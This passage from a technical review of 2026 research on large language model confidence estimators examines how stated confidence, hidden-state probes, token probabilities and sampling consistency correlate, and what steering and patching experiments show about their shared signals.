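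A cleaner test would keep the questions and the wording of the answers fixed and change only the protocol. Kim and Kang came close to this for token probability in a multiple-choice version where every prompt asked for a single letter. Changing the context moved the AUROC gap by less than 0.05 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved the gap by 0.17 on one dataset and 0.12 on the other. Fixing the form of the answer therefore does not remove the interaction in every model.

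## How strongly do the estimators agree on the same questions?

The most direct test of agreement is to score the same questions with several estimators and correlate the scores. Ghosh and colleagues did this in October 2026 for stated confidence, a hidden-state probe and sampling consistency. They found almost no correlation between stated confidence and the other two, and this result is more robust than the moderate correlation they found between the probe and sampling consistency.

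### A comparison of three signals

The models were five versions of Qwen2.5, an open family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four were instruction-tuned, and the fifth was the base version of the largest. The questions came in six tiers. Three tested recall: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult short questions. The other three tested reasoning: school arithmetic from GSM8K, easier problems from the mathematics set MATH, and harder problems from MATH. Each pairing of a model with a tier forms one cell of 500 questions, for 30 cells in total.

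Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the semantic entropy of the ten answers would be above the median for that cell. They fixed five hypotheses and the rules for judging them in advance.

| Hypothesis | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Three formats of stated confidence rank questions alike, with correlations of at least 0.60 | Falsified. Number and label: 0.126. Number and answer-or-pass choice: −0.069. Label and choice: 0.247. |
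| H1 | Sampling is the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then stated confidence | Falsified. The three calibration errors lay between 0.036 and 0.043. |
| H2 | Features of a question explain when stated confidence departs from the other signals, and do so in every cell | Not supported |
| H3 | A comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of the largest model | Not testable, because the base model used almost only two of the five labels |
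| H4 | Probes become informative at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning, and at an earlier layer in larger models | Some support for the first part, none for the second |

When asked for a number, the model gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. In 26.8% of those cases, it passed when it could answer or pass for points, even though passing had the higher expected score only when confidence was below two thirds. Clustering near the top of the scale can hide agreement between the numbers and the other measures, but it doesn't affect the correlation between the labels and the answer-or-pass choice, which was still only 0.247.

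The three correlations are also inconsistent with a single factor behind stated confidence. With one factor, the product of the correlations equals the product of three squared loadings, so it can't be negative. Here it is 0.126 · (−0.069) · 0.247 = −0.002. The violation is small, but the 95% interval for the negative correlation (−0.111 to −0.030) excludes zero. Differences between models could still explain the violation, for instance if some models both stated higher numbers and passed more often.

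For their main comparisons, Ghosh and colleagues converted the five labels into fixed probabilities. Over all the test questions, these scores correlated 0.086 with the probe and were nearly uncorrelated with sampling. Poor reliability explains only part of this low agreement. If the stated scores have a reliability of 0.247 (their correlation with the answer-or-pass choice) and the probe has a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation between them is 0.086 / √(0.247 · 0.90) = 0.18, which is still low.

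### Agreement that comes from the probe's training

Because the probe learned to predict sampling disagreement, correlating the two on new questions mainly tests how well that training worked. When a label splits the questions into equal halves, the rank correlation between a score and the label follows directly from the AUROC:

r = √3 · (AUROC − 0.5)

At its best layer, the probe's AUROC for its own label averaged 0.88 on recall and 0.79 on reasoning. By the formula, these correspond to correlations of 0.66 and 0.50. Any reasonably successful probe of this kind would therefore correlate moderately with sampling, whether or not the model has an internal confidence that both measure.

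Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the words of each question, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. The table shows their results averaged over the 24 cells that passed their checks.

| AUROC for predicting sampling disagreement | Probe at its first informative layer | Probe at its best layer | Words of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (11 cells) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
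| Reasoning (13 cells) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

By the same formula, the word classifier would correlate about 0.53 with the sampling label on recall questions, although it has no access to the model's hidden states. It could do this by learning which kinds of question get varied answers. For example, if a model's answers vary more on dates than on capitals, the word "year" helps predict the label. At the first informative layer, the probe did not beat the word classifier in 9 of the 11 recall cells.

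The best layer beat the word classifier in every cell, by 0.07 on average for recall and 0.15 for reasoning, so the hidden states probably contain more than the wording of the question. Choosing the highest of 21 results on the same data exaggerates this advantage, and so does the requirement that some layer beat the word classifier for a cell to pass the checks. That requirement has a limited effect, since 24 of the 28 cells with fitted probes passed.

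The word classifier also complicates the result on depth. In the planned test, which used five depths, probes became informative earlier for recall than for reasoning, by 14 percentage points of network depth. That result was fragile (p = 0.052 in a permutation test). In a follow-up with 21 depths, designed after those results were known, probes became informative on average 7% of the way through the network for recall and 28% for reasoning (p = 0.004). Without the school arithmetic, the gap fell from 21 points to 13. An early signal for recall does not necessarily mean that the model has already looked up the fact, because the word classifier predicts the same label about as well from the question's words.

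### How calibration can create a correlation

The raw scores from stated confidence and the probe had a correlation of 0.086. After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately within each cell, the correlation over all cells rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between cells.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two estimators score two datasets of the same size, an easy one on which a model is right 70% of the time and a hard one on which it is right 30% of the time. In each dataset, each estimator gives half of the questions a score of 0.80 and the other half 0.95. The estimators choose their halves independently, so their scores are uncorrelated both within each dataset and overall. Calibration then replaces each score with the model's accuracy on the questions in that dataset that received that score.

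| Raw score from either estimator | Calibrated score, easy dataset | Calibrated score, hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Both estimators now give every easy question a score of at least 0.61 and every hard question at most 0.39. Across the two datasets combined, their scores correlate at 0.83 and their ranks at 0.80, but within each dataset the correlation is still zero. All of the agreement comes from the calibration step, which made each estimator's scores depend on which dataset a question came from.

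### Usefulness and disagreement on matched questions

On the 842 questions with all three signals, resolution was 0.032 for stated confidence, 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for sampling. The largest possible value for these questions is 0.202, so stated confidence achieved 16% of the maximum, the probe 25% and sampling 31%. Sampling was the most useful signal, but it required about ten times as much computation.

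Resolution does not measure agreement, since two signals can have the same resolution while succeeding on different questions. The probe ranks just below sampling in resolution, as one would expect from an imitation of sampling. It was trained only to predict, from the prompt, whether disagreement among the samples was above or below the median.

Ghosh and colleagues also looked for questions on which the signals conflicted. In the planned analysis, with a cut-off of 0.5, 90 of 831 questions had low stated confidence but high agreement among samples, and nine had the reverse. This imbalance is weak evidence that the models understate their confidence, because in eight of the nine cells the calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5 and so could not count as high. All 90 questions came from two cells, and the nine reverse cases came from one.

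Without the cut-off, stated confidence minus sampling agreement averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The average is close to zero largely because calibration moves both signals towards the same success rate. Neither the length of a question nor the presence of digits, a year or several named entities predicted the size of the gap.

### Estimators that share their raw material

Other studies report high correlations, mostly between scores computed from the same data. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade student answers to 14 questions. Each model graded each answer five times, and the researchers computed 14 measures of uncertainty from the five results. Four used only the grades, and the other ten compared the model's written reasons for its grades. Measures of the same type correlated strongly. Those that compared reasons by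 shared words correlated moderately with those that compared them by numerical representations of meaning. The average correlations were generally above 0.5.

The four grade-based measures correlate strongly partly because they are all computed from how the grades split. On a question with four possible grades, five gradings can split in only six ways, such as four against one or three against two, so the measures would correlate even if the grades were random. The grade-based and reason-based measures carry some different information. Grade-based measures predicted errors better for the weakest grader, Stable LM 2, and reason-based measures did better for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. But every measure in the study comes from repeated samples, so the results can't show whether sampling-based measures agree with probes or token probabilities.

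Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, covered more methods, applying 46 estimators to three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were answering from a supplied document, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and recognising questions about things that do not exist. They computed correlations within each of the 12 model-task pairs and then averaged them, so differences in task difficulty could not inflate the result.

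Six of the seven estimators that detected errors best on average, if the number of tokens in the answer counts as an estimator, fell into two groups:

- **Probability-based scores.** Sequence probability correlated at least 0.78 with a version that counts only the alternatives that would change a claim's meaning, and with a version that also considers how much sampled answers differ. A fourth score had weaker links to these three.
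- **Length and attention.** The number of tokens in the answer correlated 0.61 with a score computed from attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

The seventh, Eccentricity, measures how widely sampled answers are scattered, based on whether they contradict one another. It correlated only weakly with all the others. This is the closest available comparison between token probability and sampling, and it shows little sign of a strong common factor.

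We can also use the two groups to roughly test the one-factor model. Under this model, if three scores all correlate at least 0.78 with one another, at least one of them must have a loading of √0.78 = 0.88 or more. Length and the attention score correlate at 0.61, so one of them must have a loading of at least √0.61 = 0.78. These two high-loading scores, one from each group, should then correlate at least 0.88 · 0.78 = 0.69. Agnimo and colleagues found that the correlations across the groups were below 0.61, so one factor does not fit, at least for averages over 12 settings.

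The second factor is probably answer length, since the attention score adds up contributions from all the tokens. Length can also predict errors by itself. When Llama-2-13B answered from documents, the share of answers with unsupported statements rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest fifth. Token count predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty estimator in that setting, but only 0.54 to 0.57 among answers of similar length.

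The estimators' ranking by AUROC barely carried over from one task to another (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.09 to 0.13 for a given model). If all the estimators measured one construct with fixed loadings, the same estimator should be best on every task where confidence predicts errors. Part of the change in ranking may be noise, because most estimators were close to chance on the document task.

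### Weak correlations and missing ones

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, compared P(True) with a score that belongs to none of the usual families. Their score measures how much the average probability of the answer's tokens would change if the model's weights changed slightly:

uncertainty = ‖g‖², where g is the gradient of that average probability with respect to the weights

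A large value suggests that slightly different training would have changed the model's support for the answer, so the value should be high when P(True) is low. In four models of 1 billion parameters or more, the rank correlations had the expected negative sign but were weak, between −0.10 and −0.27. The two scores share about 1% to 7% of the variance in their ranks.

On TruthfulQA, one of the two question sets, the correlation was −0.23 when all models were pooled, stronger than in any single model (−0.11 to −0.20). Differences between models must have strengthened it, as differences between cells did for Ghosh and colleagues. Grünefeld and colleagues warn that the gradient score has a different, unknown scale in each model, which makes the pooled correlation hard to interpret.

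They conclude that the gradient score and P(True) capture largely distinct information. That may be right, but the gradient score could also be a poor measure of confidence. On TriviaQA, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.69 for P(True). It is also designed to measure only uncertainty about the weights, so even a perfect version could differ from a measure of total uncertainty.

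The largest recent comparison of signals, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), does not report correlations between them. It tested 23 model variants on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. It compared the probability of the chosen letter, agreement among ten samples, a stated percentage, and a hedge such as "probably", which it converted into a range using native speakers' ratings. Letter probability was the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement among samples, hedges and percentages.

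Instruction tuning generally improved discrimination but worsened calibration for letter probability and sampling, while it improved calibration for percentages and hedges. This difference is consistent with internal and stated confidence being separate constructs, but it is weak evidence about how the signals correlate, because calibration can change without any change in how a signal ranks the questions. Letter probability and sampling were also almost certain to change together, because the sampling share estimates the letter probability.

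The ranking of the signals also depended on the answer format. With five instruction-tuned models and no answer options, hedges had a lower calibration error than average token probability (0.490 against 0.537). Both signals barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.564 for hedges and 0.554 for token probability, so they can't share much information about correctness. Even the letter probabilities depended on the prompt, as Kim and Kang found for longer answers. The letter probabilities' calibration error was 0.11 after a plain question and 0.28 when the prompt also showed examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge.

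### Difficulty and general competence as rival explanations

Difficulty can explain a correlation between two estimators only to the extent that both correlate with it. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used 500 problems from each of two mathematics datasets. For each model they studied, they measured a problem's difficulty as the share of the other models that got it wrong. The table gives the average rank correlation between each signal and difficulty.

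| Signal | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, correct answers only | HARP, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement after rewording | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

If two signals had only difficulty in common, their correlation would be the product of each signal's correlation with difficulty. On E2H-AMC, semantic entropy and disagreement after rewording would then correlate at 0.508 · 0.557 = 0.28, and semantic entropy and token entropy at 0.13. The true contribution of difficulty is probably larger, because estimating difficulty from whether a few models pass or fail introduces error. So an observed correlation of 0.30 between two estimators would be poor evidence that they share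 anything specific to one model's confidence.

Some connection between the signals and difficulty is reasonable, because a model should be less sure of its answers to hard problems. Wrong answers don't fully explain the connection, because even among problems that a model solved, most signals indicated more uncertainty on those that other models failed (last two columns).

Stated confidence may also be hard to distinguish from the model's general assessment of its own competence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding, ability and self-esteem from 1 to 10, along with how pleasant the task was and how relevant it was to the model's goals. A factor analysis separated the ratings into a competence factor, covering effort, understanding and ability, and an affect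 factor, though the separation was unclear in one small Qwen reasoning model. Confidence is a judgement of likely success, so it presumably belongs with the competence ratings.

If so, stated confidence may partly reflect how capable a model presents itself as being in general, much as liking may have raised all the schoolchildren's ratings in Campbell and Fiske's example. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that the ratings changed little when they asked for one at a time, which suggests that asking for all seven together did not cause any such effect.

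However, the competence ratings differ in how well they predict failure. The best single rating, usually effort or ability, outperformed confidence by 7 to 10 AUROC points on average. Adding effort to confidence also improved predictions. Effort may contain separate information, or it may be a second measure of the same self-assessment that helps because confidence ratings are too high to distinguish many answers.

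Averaging all seven ratings predicted less accurately than confidence alone, with an AUROC 0.07 to 0.12 lower. This is evidence against a single factor behind all seven, as expected when three of them concern affect. Averaging only the four competence-related ratings would better distinguish between the two explanations. The analysis covers only what models report about themselves, so it can't show whether internal estimators share the competence factor.

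### Which structures fit, and which correlations are missing

A single factor without method effects fits these results poorly because it can't reproduce the correlations among the three formats of stated confidence, or those between probability-based scores and scores based on length and attention. A common factor with strong method factors fits better, because most of the high correlations are between scores that use the same samples or the same token probabilities. Several correlated constructs, or an index with no common cause, could also produce this pattern.

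Separating method factors from constructs requires measuring several traits, each by the same several methods, and none of these studies does that. Bhattacharyya et al. measured several traits, but only by self-report. Ghosh et al. and Agnimo et al. used several methods to measure confidence but did not apply them to a second trait. Bao et al. added difficulty as a second trait but measured it in only one way.

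The more basic gap concerns the three internal estimators themselves.

| Study | Hidden-state probe | Token probability | Sampling consistency | Question-by-question correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Trained on sampling disagreement | No | Yes | Probe with sampling |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Scores for how unusual a hidden state is, not for correctness | Yes | Yes | Token probability with sampling |
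| Terranova and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Sampling measures with one another |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | P(True) with the gradient score |
| Bao and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Each signal with difficulty |

None of these studies correlates a probe trained on correctness with token probability or with sampling consistency. The weak correlation between token probability and sampling is based on one measure of scatter and averaged over tasks that include long answers, where sequence probability depends heavily on length. A convincing comparison would score the same short answers with all three estimators and report correlations within each dataset, along with the reliability of each score.

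Much of the material for such a study already exists. Ghosh and colleagues have published their raw generations, and the Qwen2.5 models are open, so a researcher could compute token probabilities for the saved answers and train new probes on whether those answers were correct, without sampling new ones. With 100 test questions per cell, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.1, so averages over many cells would be more informative than any single correlation.

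## Do the estimators draw on the same internal signal?

Two estimators can correlate weakly because they measure separate signals, or because each distorts the same signal in its own way. Changing one part of a model's computation and seeing which estimators' scores change can help distinguish these explanations. Most such experiments compare stated confidence with one internal estimator.

### Two accounts of confidence

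Neuroscientists have long debated two accounts of how confidence in a decision arises. In the first-order account, one signal determines both the choice and the confidence. For example, someone judging which of two lights is brighter picks the one that looks brighter, and feels surer when the difference looks larger. In the second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation that uses partly different information from the choice itself.

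The first-order account holds that a language model's stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out that if a model always writes its most likely token, these probabilities always favour the answer it chose. They can therefore show that the preference was weak, but not that another answer was better. A model that evaluated its answers separately from these probabilities could recognise an error after making it.

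The first-order account predicts that token probabilities explain most of the repeatable variation in stated confidence, and that disturbing the hidden state that produced the answer also disturbs stated confidence. The second-order account predicts a signal that forms once the model has an answer to evaluate and contains information the token probabilities lack. Neither account establishes how many constructs there are. A second evaluation could be another estimate of the same credence, as when someone checks a sum by a different method.

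### How a model computes the confidence it states

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these predictions mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model first answered trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each question with the answer it had given, followed by a line break and a request to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The model can't use later text when it processes the line break, so the hidden state there can't depend on the request. If that state contains a confidence signal, the model computed it without being asked.

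| Experiment | What the researchers did | Result at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the average difference between the states for 25 highly rated and 25 poorly rated answers, or subtracted it | Ratings rose or fell accordingly, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 |
| Patching | Replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which cut the rating to the lowest level, then restored the original state at one position | Restoring layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence |
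| Noising | Replaced the state with an average over 100 questions | Ratings were partly disrupted |
| Swapping | Replaced the state with the one from another question | Ratings moved towards the other question's confidence |

The same interventions one token later had almost no effect, and patching there recovered −1.4%. The steering direction was derived from 50 answers that were all correct, so it does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings caused some disruption but no comparable shift, so the line break probably stores more than the answer's content.

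The interventions also worked at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, but only from about layer 30. This suggests that the signal forms at the line break and then moves to the last token. When the researchers stopped the last token from reading the question and answer directly, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant position. Blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings with a short prompt. With the full prompt, blocking the line break changed no more ratings than blocking an irrelevant position, probably because the tokens in between also carry the signal.

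Kumaran and colleagues then tested how well token probabilities explain the model's stated confidence. They summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. The 38% may be an underestimate, because a separate analysis with a tuned regression found that the hidden state explained about 75% in total. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises the share explained by token probabilities only to 16% (0.10 / 0.63), if the correlation of 0.63 between ratings from two runs is taken as their reliability.

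Similarly, steering, patching and noising at the colon just before the answer left the ratings unchanged, even though the final-layer state there produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as the second-order account predicts.

The experiments rule out a simple readout of the answer's token probabilities, but not a readout of the model's probability for the answer's meaning. In the Canberra example, a model that reported the 0.60 for all phrasings of "Canberra" would be reporting its own output distribution, even though the 0.35 for one string would predict that report poorly. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) showed that hidden states contain such information by training a predictor to estimate a meaning's probability from them without sampling. The null result at the colon doesn't rule out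 this kind of readout either, because the answer was already in the prompt and the model could recompute the answer's probability at later positions. Comparing the line-break signal with sampling consistency would help, but Kumaran and colleagues did not measure sampling consistency.

A signal that carries additional information also doesn't necessarily predict correctness better. Mean log-probability predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is right. Both findings would make sense if the model evaluates something like an answer's plausibility, since wrong answers can also be plausible.

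### Do orthogonal directions mean separate signals?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to look for the two signals as directions in the hidden state. One probe was trained to predict the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct, and the other to predict the stated confidence. One prompt asked a model only to solve a problem, another asked only how confident it was that it could, and a third asked for both.

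In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposite ones. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents the two signals separately.

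That inference does not follow from the cosine alone. Two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ give the readings w₁ᵀh and w₂ᵀh for a hidden state h. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states across questions, the readings correlate at

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The cosine is the same formula without Σ. The two are guaranteed to match only if hidden states vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between coordinates. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, that correlate at 0.9:

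w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

The two probes' weight vectors are orthogonal (cosine 0). But their readings each have a variance of 1 and a covariance, w₁ᵀΣw₂, of 0.9, so the readings correlate at 0.9. The two probes would therefore rank the questions in nearly the same order.

The opposite error is also possible, because readings along almost parallel directions can be uncorrelated. For example, w₁ = (1, 0.1) and w₂ = (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the first coordinate has a variance of 0.01, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then the covariance of the readings is w₁ᵀΣw₂ = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.

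Real hidden states are closer to these examples than to the equal-variance case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that states with 8,192 dimensions effectively varied along fewer than 100. Comparing truthfulness probes using the formula with Σ explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another, while plain cosine explained 56%.

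One might also expect related signals to have orthogonal directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks tended to store correlated features at right angles. A low cosine is also the default in a high-dimensional space. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√3,584, or ±0.017. Even probes for the same target may not be parallel. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found an agreement of about 0.71 between probes from different training runs on a small Sudoku-solving network.

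*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) relied on the same inference. It trained probes for six kinds of self-assessment, found an average absolute cosine below 0.06 between them, and took this as confirmation that they don't reflect a single factor. But one direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance among the average activation differences for the six kinds. The paper attributes this to a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt.

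Miao and Ungar ran further checks that address part of the problem. They found several predictive directions for each target instead of one, then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of readings from the two sets of directions that correlate most strongly across questions. The strongest correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and 0.40 at its highest. This check takes Σ into account, so it is much better evidence of separation than the cosine. Removing ten accuracy directions from the hidden states also left 96% to 99% of the confidence probe's explained variance intact. However, the accuracy directions in these checks explained at most about a third of the variance in accuracy, compared with 55% for the original probe, so the checks may have missed information that the two signals share.

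### A change of sign when the model solves and rates together

Miao and Ungar also compared two contrastive directions, which are differences between average hidden states, one from low to high stated confidence and the other from low to high accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that working on a problem distorts the model's confidence in it.

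The timing does not fit this explanation well. The joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the researchers took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written either. The states could reflect preparation to solve the problem or the different wording of the prompt.

The change of sign is hard to interpret because contrastive directions have a different geometry from probe weights. With enough data, a least-squares probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates and c lists each coordinate's covariance with the target. A difference between averages points roughly along c instead. In the example with two correlated coordinates, the probe weights are orthogonal, but the contrastive directions are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. The same pair of signals can therefore look unrelated or almost identical,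 depending on the method. Correlating stated confidence with accuracy across questions under each prompt would test for contamination more directly.

Interventions could provide stronger evidence than either kind of angle. A researcher could steer the model along the confidence direction, w₁, and measure whether sampling consistency and token probability also change on the same questions. Rereading the accuracy probe, whose direction is w₂, at the steered layer would not be enough, because adding αw₁ to the hidden state changes the probe's output by αw₂ᵀw₁, which is zero for orthogonal directions regardless of how later layers use the change.

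Miao and Ungar steered Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence on mathematics problems, moving its average rating from 18% to 86%. They built the steering direction partly from prompts that told the model to be cautious or to trust itself, so it may represent an instructed tone rather than doubt about the problem. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, stronger steering also lowered its accuracy. This could mean that the two signals interact, or only that strong steering disrupts the model's work.

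### A probe followed through a conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, changed the input instead of the hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 trivia questions, and Tran trained a linear probe to predict which first answers were correct. Tran then froze the probe and continued each conversation in four ways. The user asked again, agreed with the answer, objected and gave a wrong answer, or objected and gave the right one. The table shows the average change in four confidence scores after the user's message.

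| User's message | Stated confidence | Length-normalised probability | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

A single credence could drive all four scores even if they respond to different interventions and disagree about the same conversation, because each score could also respond to something else. Token probability, for example, may rise only because the model's earlier answer is now in the text and easy to repeat. Tran's argument that such measures cannot all estimate one underlying confidence is therefore too strong. We also can't tell from an average shift whether two scores rank the questions alike.

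In the same experiment, token probability, the probe and P(True) ranked the first answers about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.85 (the probe was scored on questions outside its training data). After the user offered a wrong answer, AUROC fell to 0.63 for token probability and 0.65 for the probe, stayed at 0.86 for P(True), and rose from 0.56 to 0.73 for stated confidence. Measures that seem interchangeable on a single question can therefore perform differently when a user disagrees. Among answers that stayed wrong, the changes in the probe and in token probability were also only weakly related (rank correlations from −0.09 to 0.27).

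The probe's reading rose by 0.38 when a wrong answer stayed wrong after the user asked again, and by 0.64 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one the user had supplied. Tran concludes that the probe follows whichever answer the model keeps, and compares this with a finding that stated confidence tracks later commitment better than correctness. The rise may also reflect differences in hidden states later in a conversation, since the probe was trained on first answers. A general shift in the states is not the whole explanation, though, because a probe trained on shuffled labels showed almost no rise in this model.

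### What different estimators can see

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, ask what information is available at each stage of a model's computation. The outputs of the network's components add up to the hidden state, the hidden state determines the next token's probabilities, and the probabilities of whole answers determine the probabilities of their meanings. Each step can lose information. For instance, grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

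Liang and colleagues measured the loss by training classifiers to predict correctness from increasingly large sets of features. The smallest set described the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 sampled answers. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
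| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Token probabilities and hidden states together added at most 0.043 to what the sampled meanings provided. In the other two models, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added at most 0.017. The samples therefore already contained most of the information about correctness that these classifiers could use. The hidden states helped most on errors the model made with high token probability, which fits the earlier point that sampling misses mistakes a model makes every time.

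Liang and colleagues also split the hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that affects them weakly. The weak part predicted correctness well by itself, but adding it to the strong part barely improved the prediction. The information a correctness probe extracts from the weak part therefore seems largely to duplicate information in the output.

This overlap is in information about correctness, which might reflect the question's difficulty rather than the model's confidence. A classifier that saw only a question's words could likewise predict disagreement among samples. The feature sets were also nested, so the experiment doesn't show how well hidden states would predict correctness without the samples.

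*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a shared source, based on multiple-choice questions. It used the model's hidden state just before the answer to predict both stated confidence and a calibrated score from token probabilities. Adding the hidden state to the token score explained a further 27% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding it to stated confidence explained a further 45% of the variance in the token score. Once the hidden state was included, each score explained less than 0.3% of additional variance in the other. The paper concludes that both are imperfect readouts of one richer representation.

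However, a hidden state can hold many unrelated quantities, so two scores can be read from the same state without sharing a signal. If one coordinate determined stated confidence and an independent coordinate determined token probability, the state would still predict both, and neither score would add anything to what the state already provides. The result shows that the state contains the information for both scores, but not that the scores have a common cause.

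The finding seems to conflict with the null result in Gemma at the colon before the answer. The format may explain the difference, because in a multiple-choice test the model has read all the options by the time it reaches the colon and could already have evaluated them. The model's state at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither score.

### Answer logits as a decision variable

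Token probability has the best-supported interpretation in terms of one underlying signal, at least when a model chooses between two options. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, borrowed a test from research on animals. In their model of a decision,

d = Δ + ε

where Δ is the evidence for one option over the other, ε is noise, and d is the decision variable. The sign of d determines the choice. The probability that the choice is correct rises with the size of d. The researchers tested whether the difference between the logits of the two answers behaves like d, which requires four things:

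- The model chooses an option more often as the evidence for it grows.
- The logit difference rises steadily with the evidence.
- Among equally difficult cases, a larger logit difference makes a correct answer more likely.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference grows on correct answers and shrinks on errors.

The last requirement is the most demanding. When the evidence is strong, noise rarely pushes d across zero, and when it does, d usually ends up close to zero. Errors on easy cases should therefore have small logit differences.

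Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen that accepts images, met all four requirements when it judged which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was round. On the contrast task, as the evidence got stronger, the size of the logit difference rose when the model was correct (slope 8.08) and fell when it was wrong (slope −1.11). The model gives the same logits for the same image, so the researchers introduced noise by varying irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, gave similar results on the tasks they were given, except that Gemma 3's slope on errors was flat in the contrast task.

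The pattern also held when Qwen had to recall which of two cities has more people. It was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs, but among pairs with similar population ratios, a larger logit difference still predicted a correct answer. On questions about blurred pictures of several objects, the logit difference predicted correctness but never shrank on errors as the picture became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues consider this result inconclusive, because blur removes evidence without favouring either answer and nobody knows what evidence the model uses instead.

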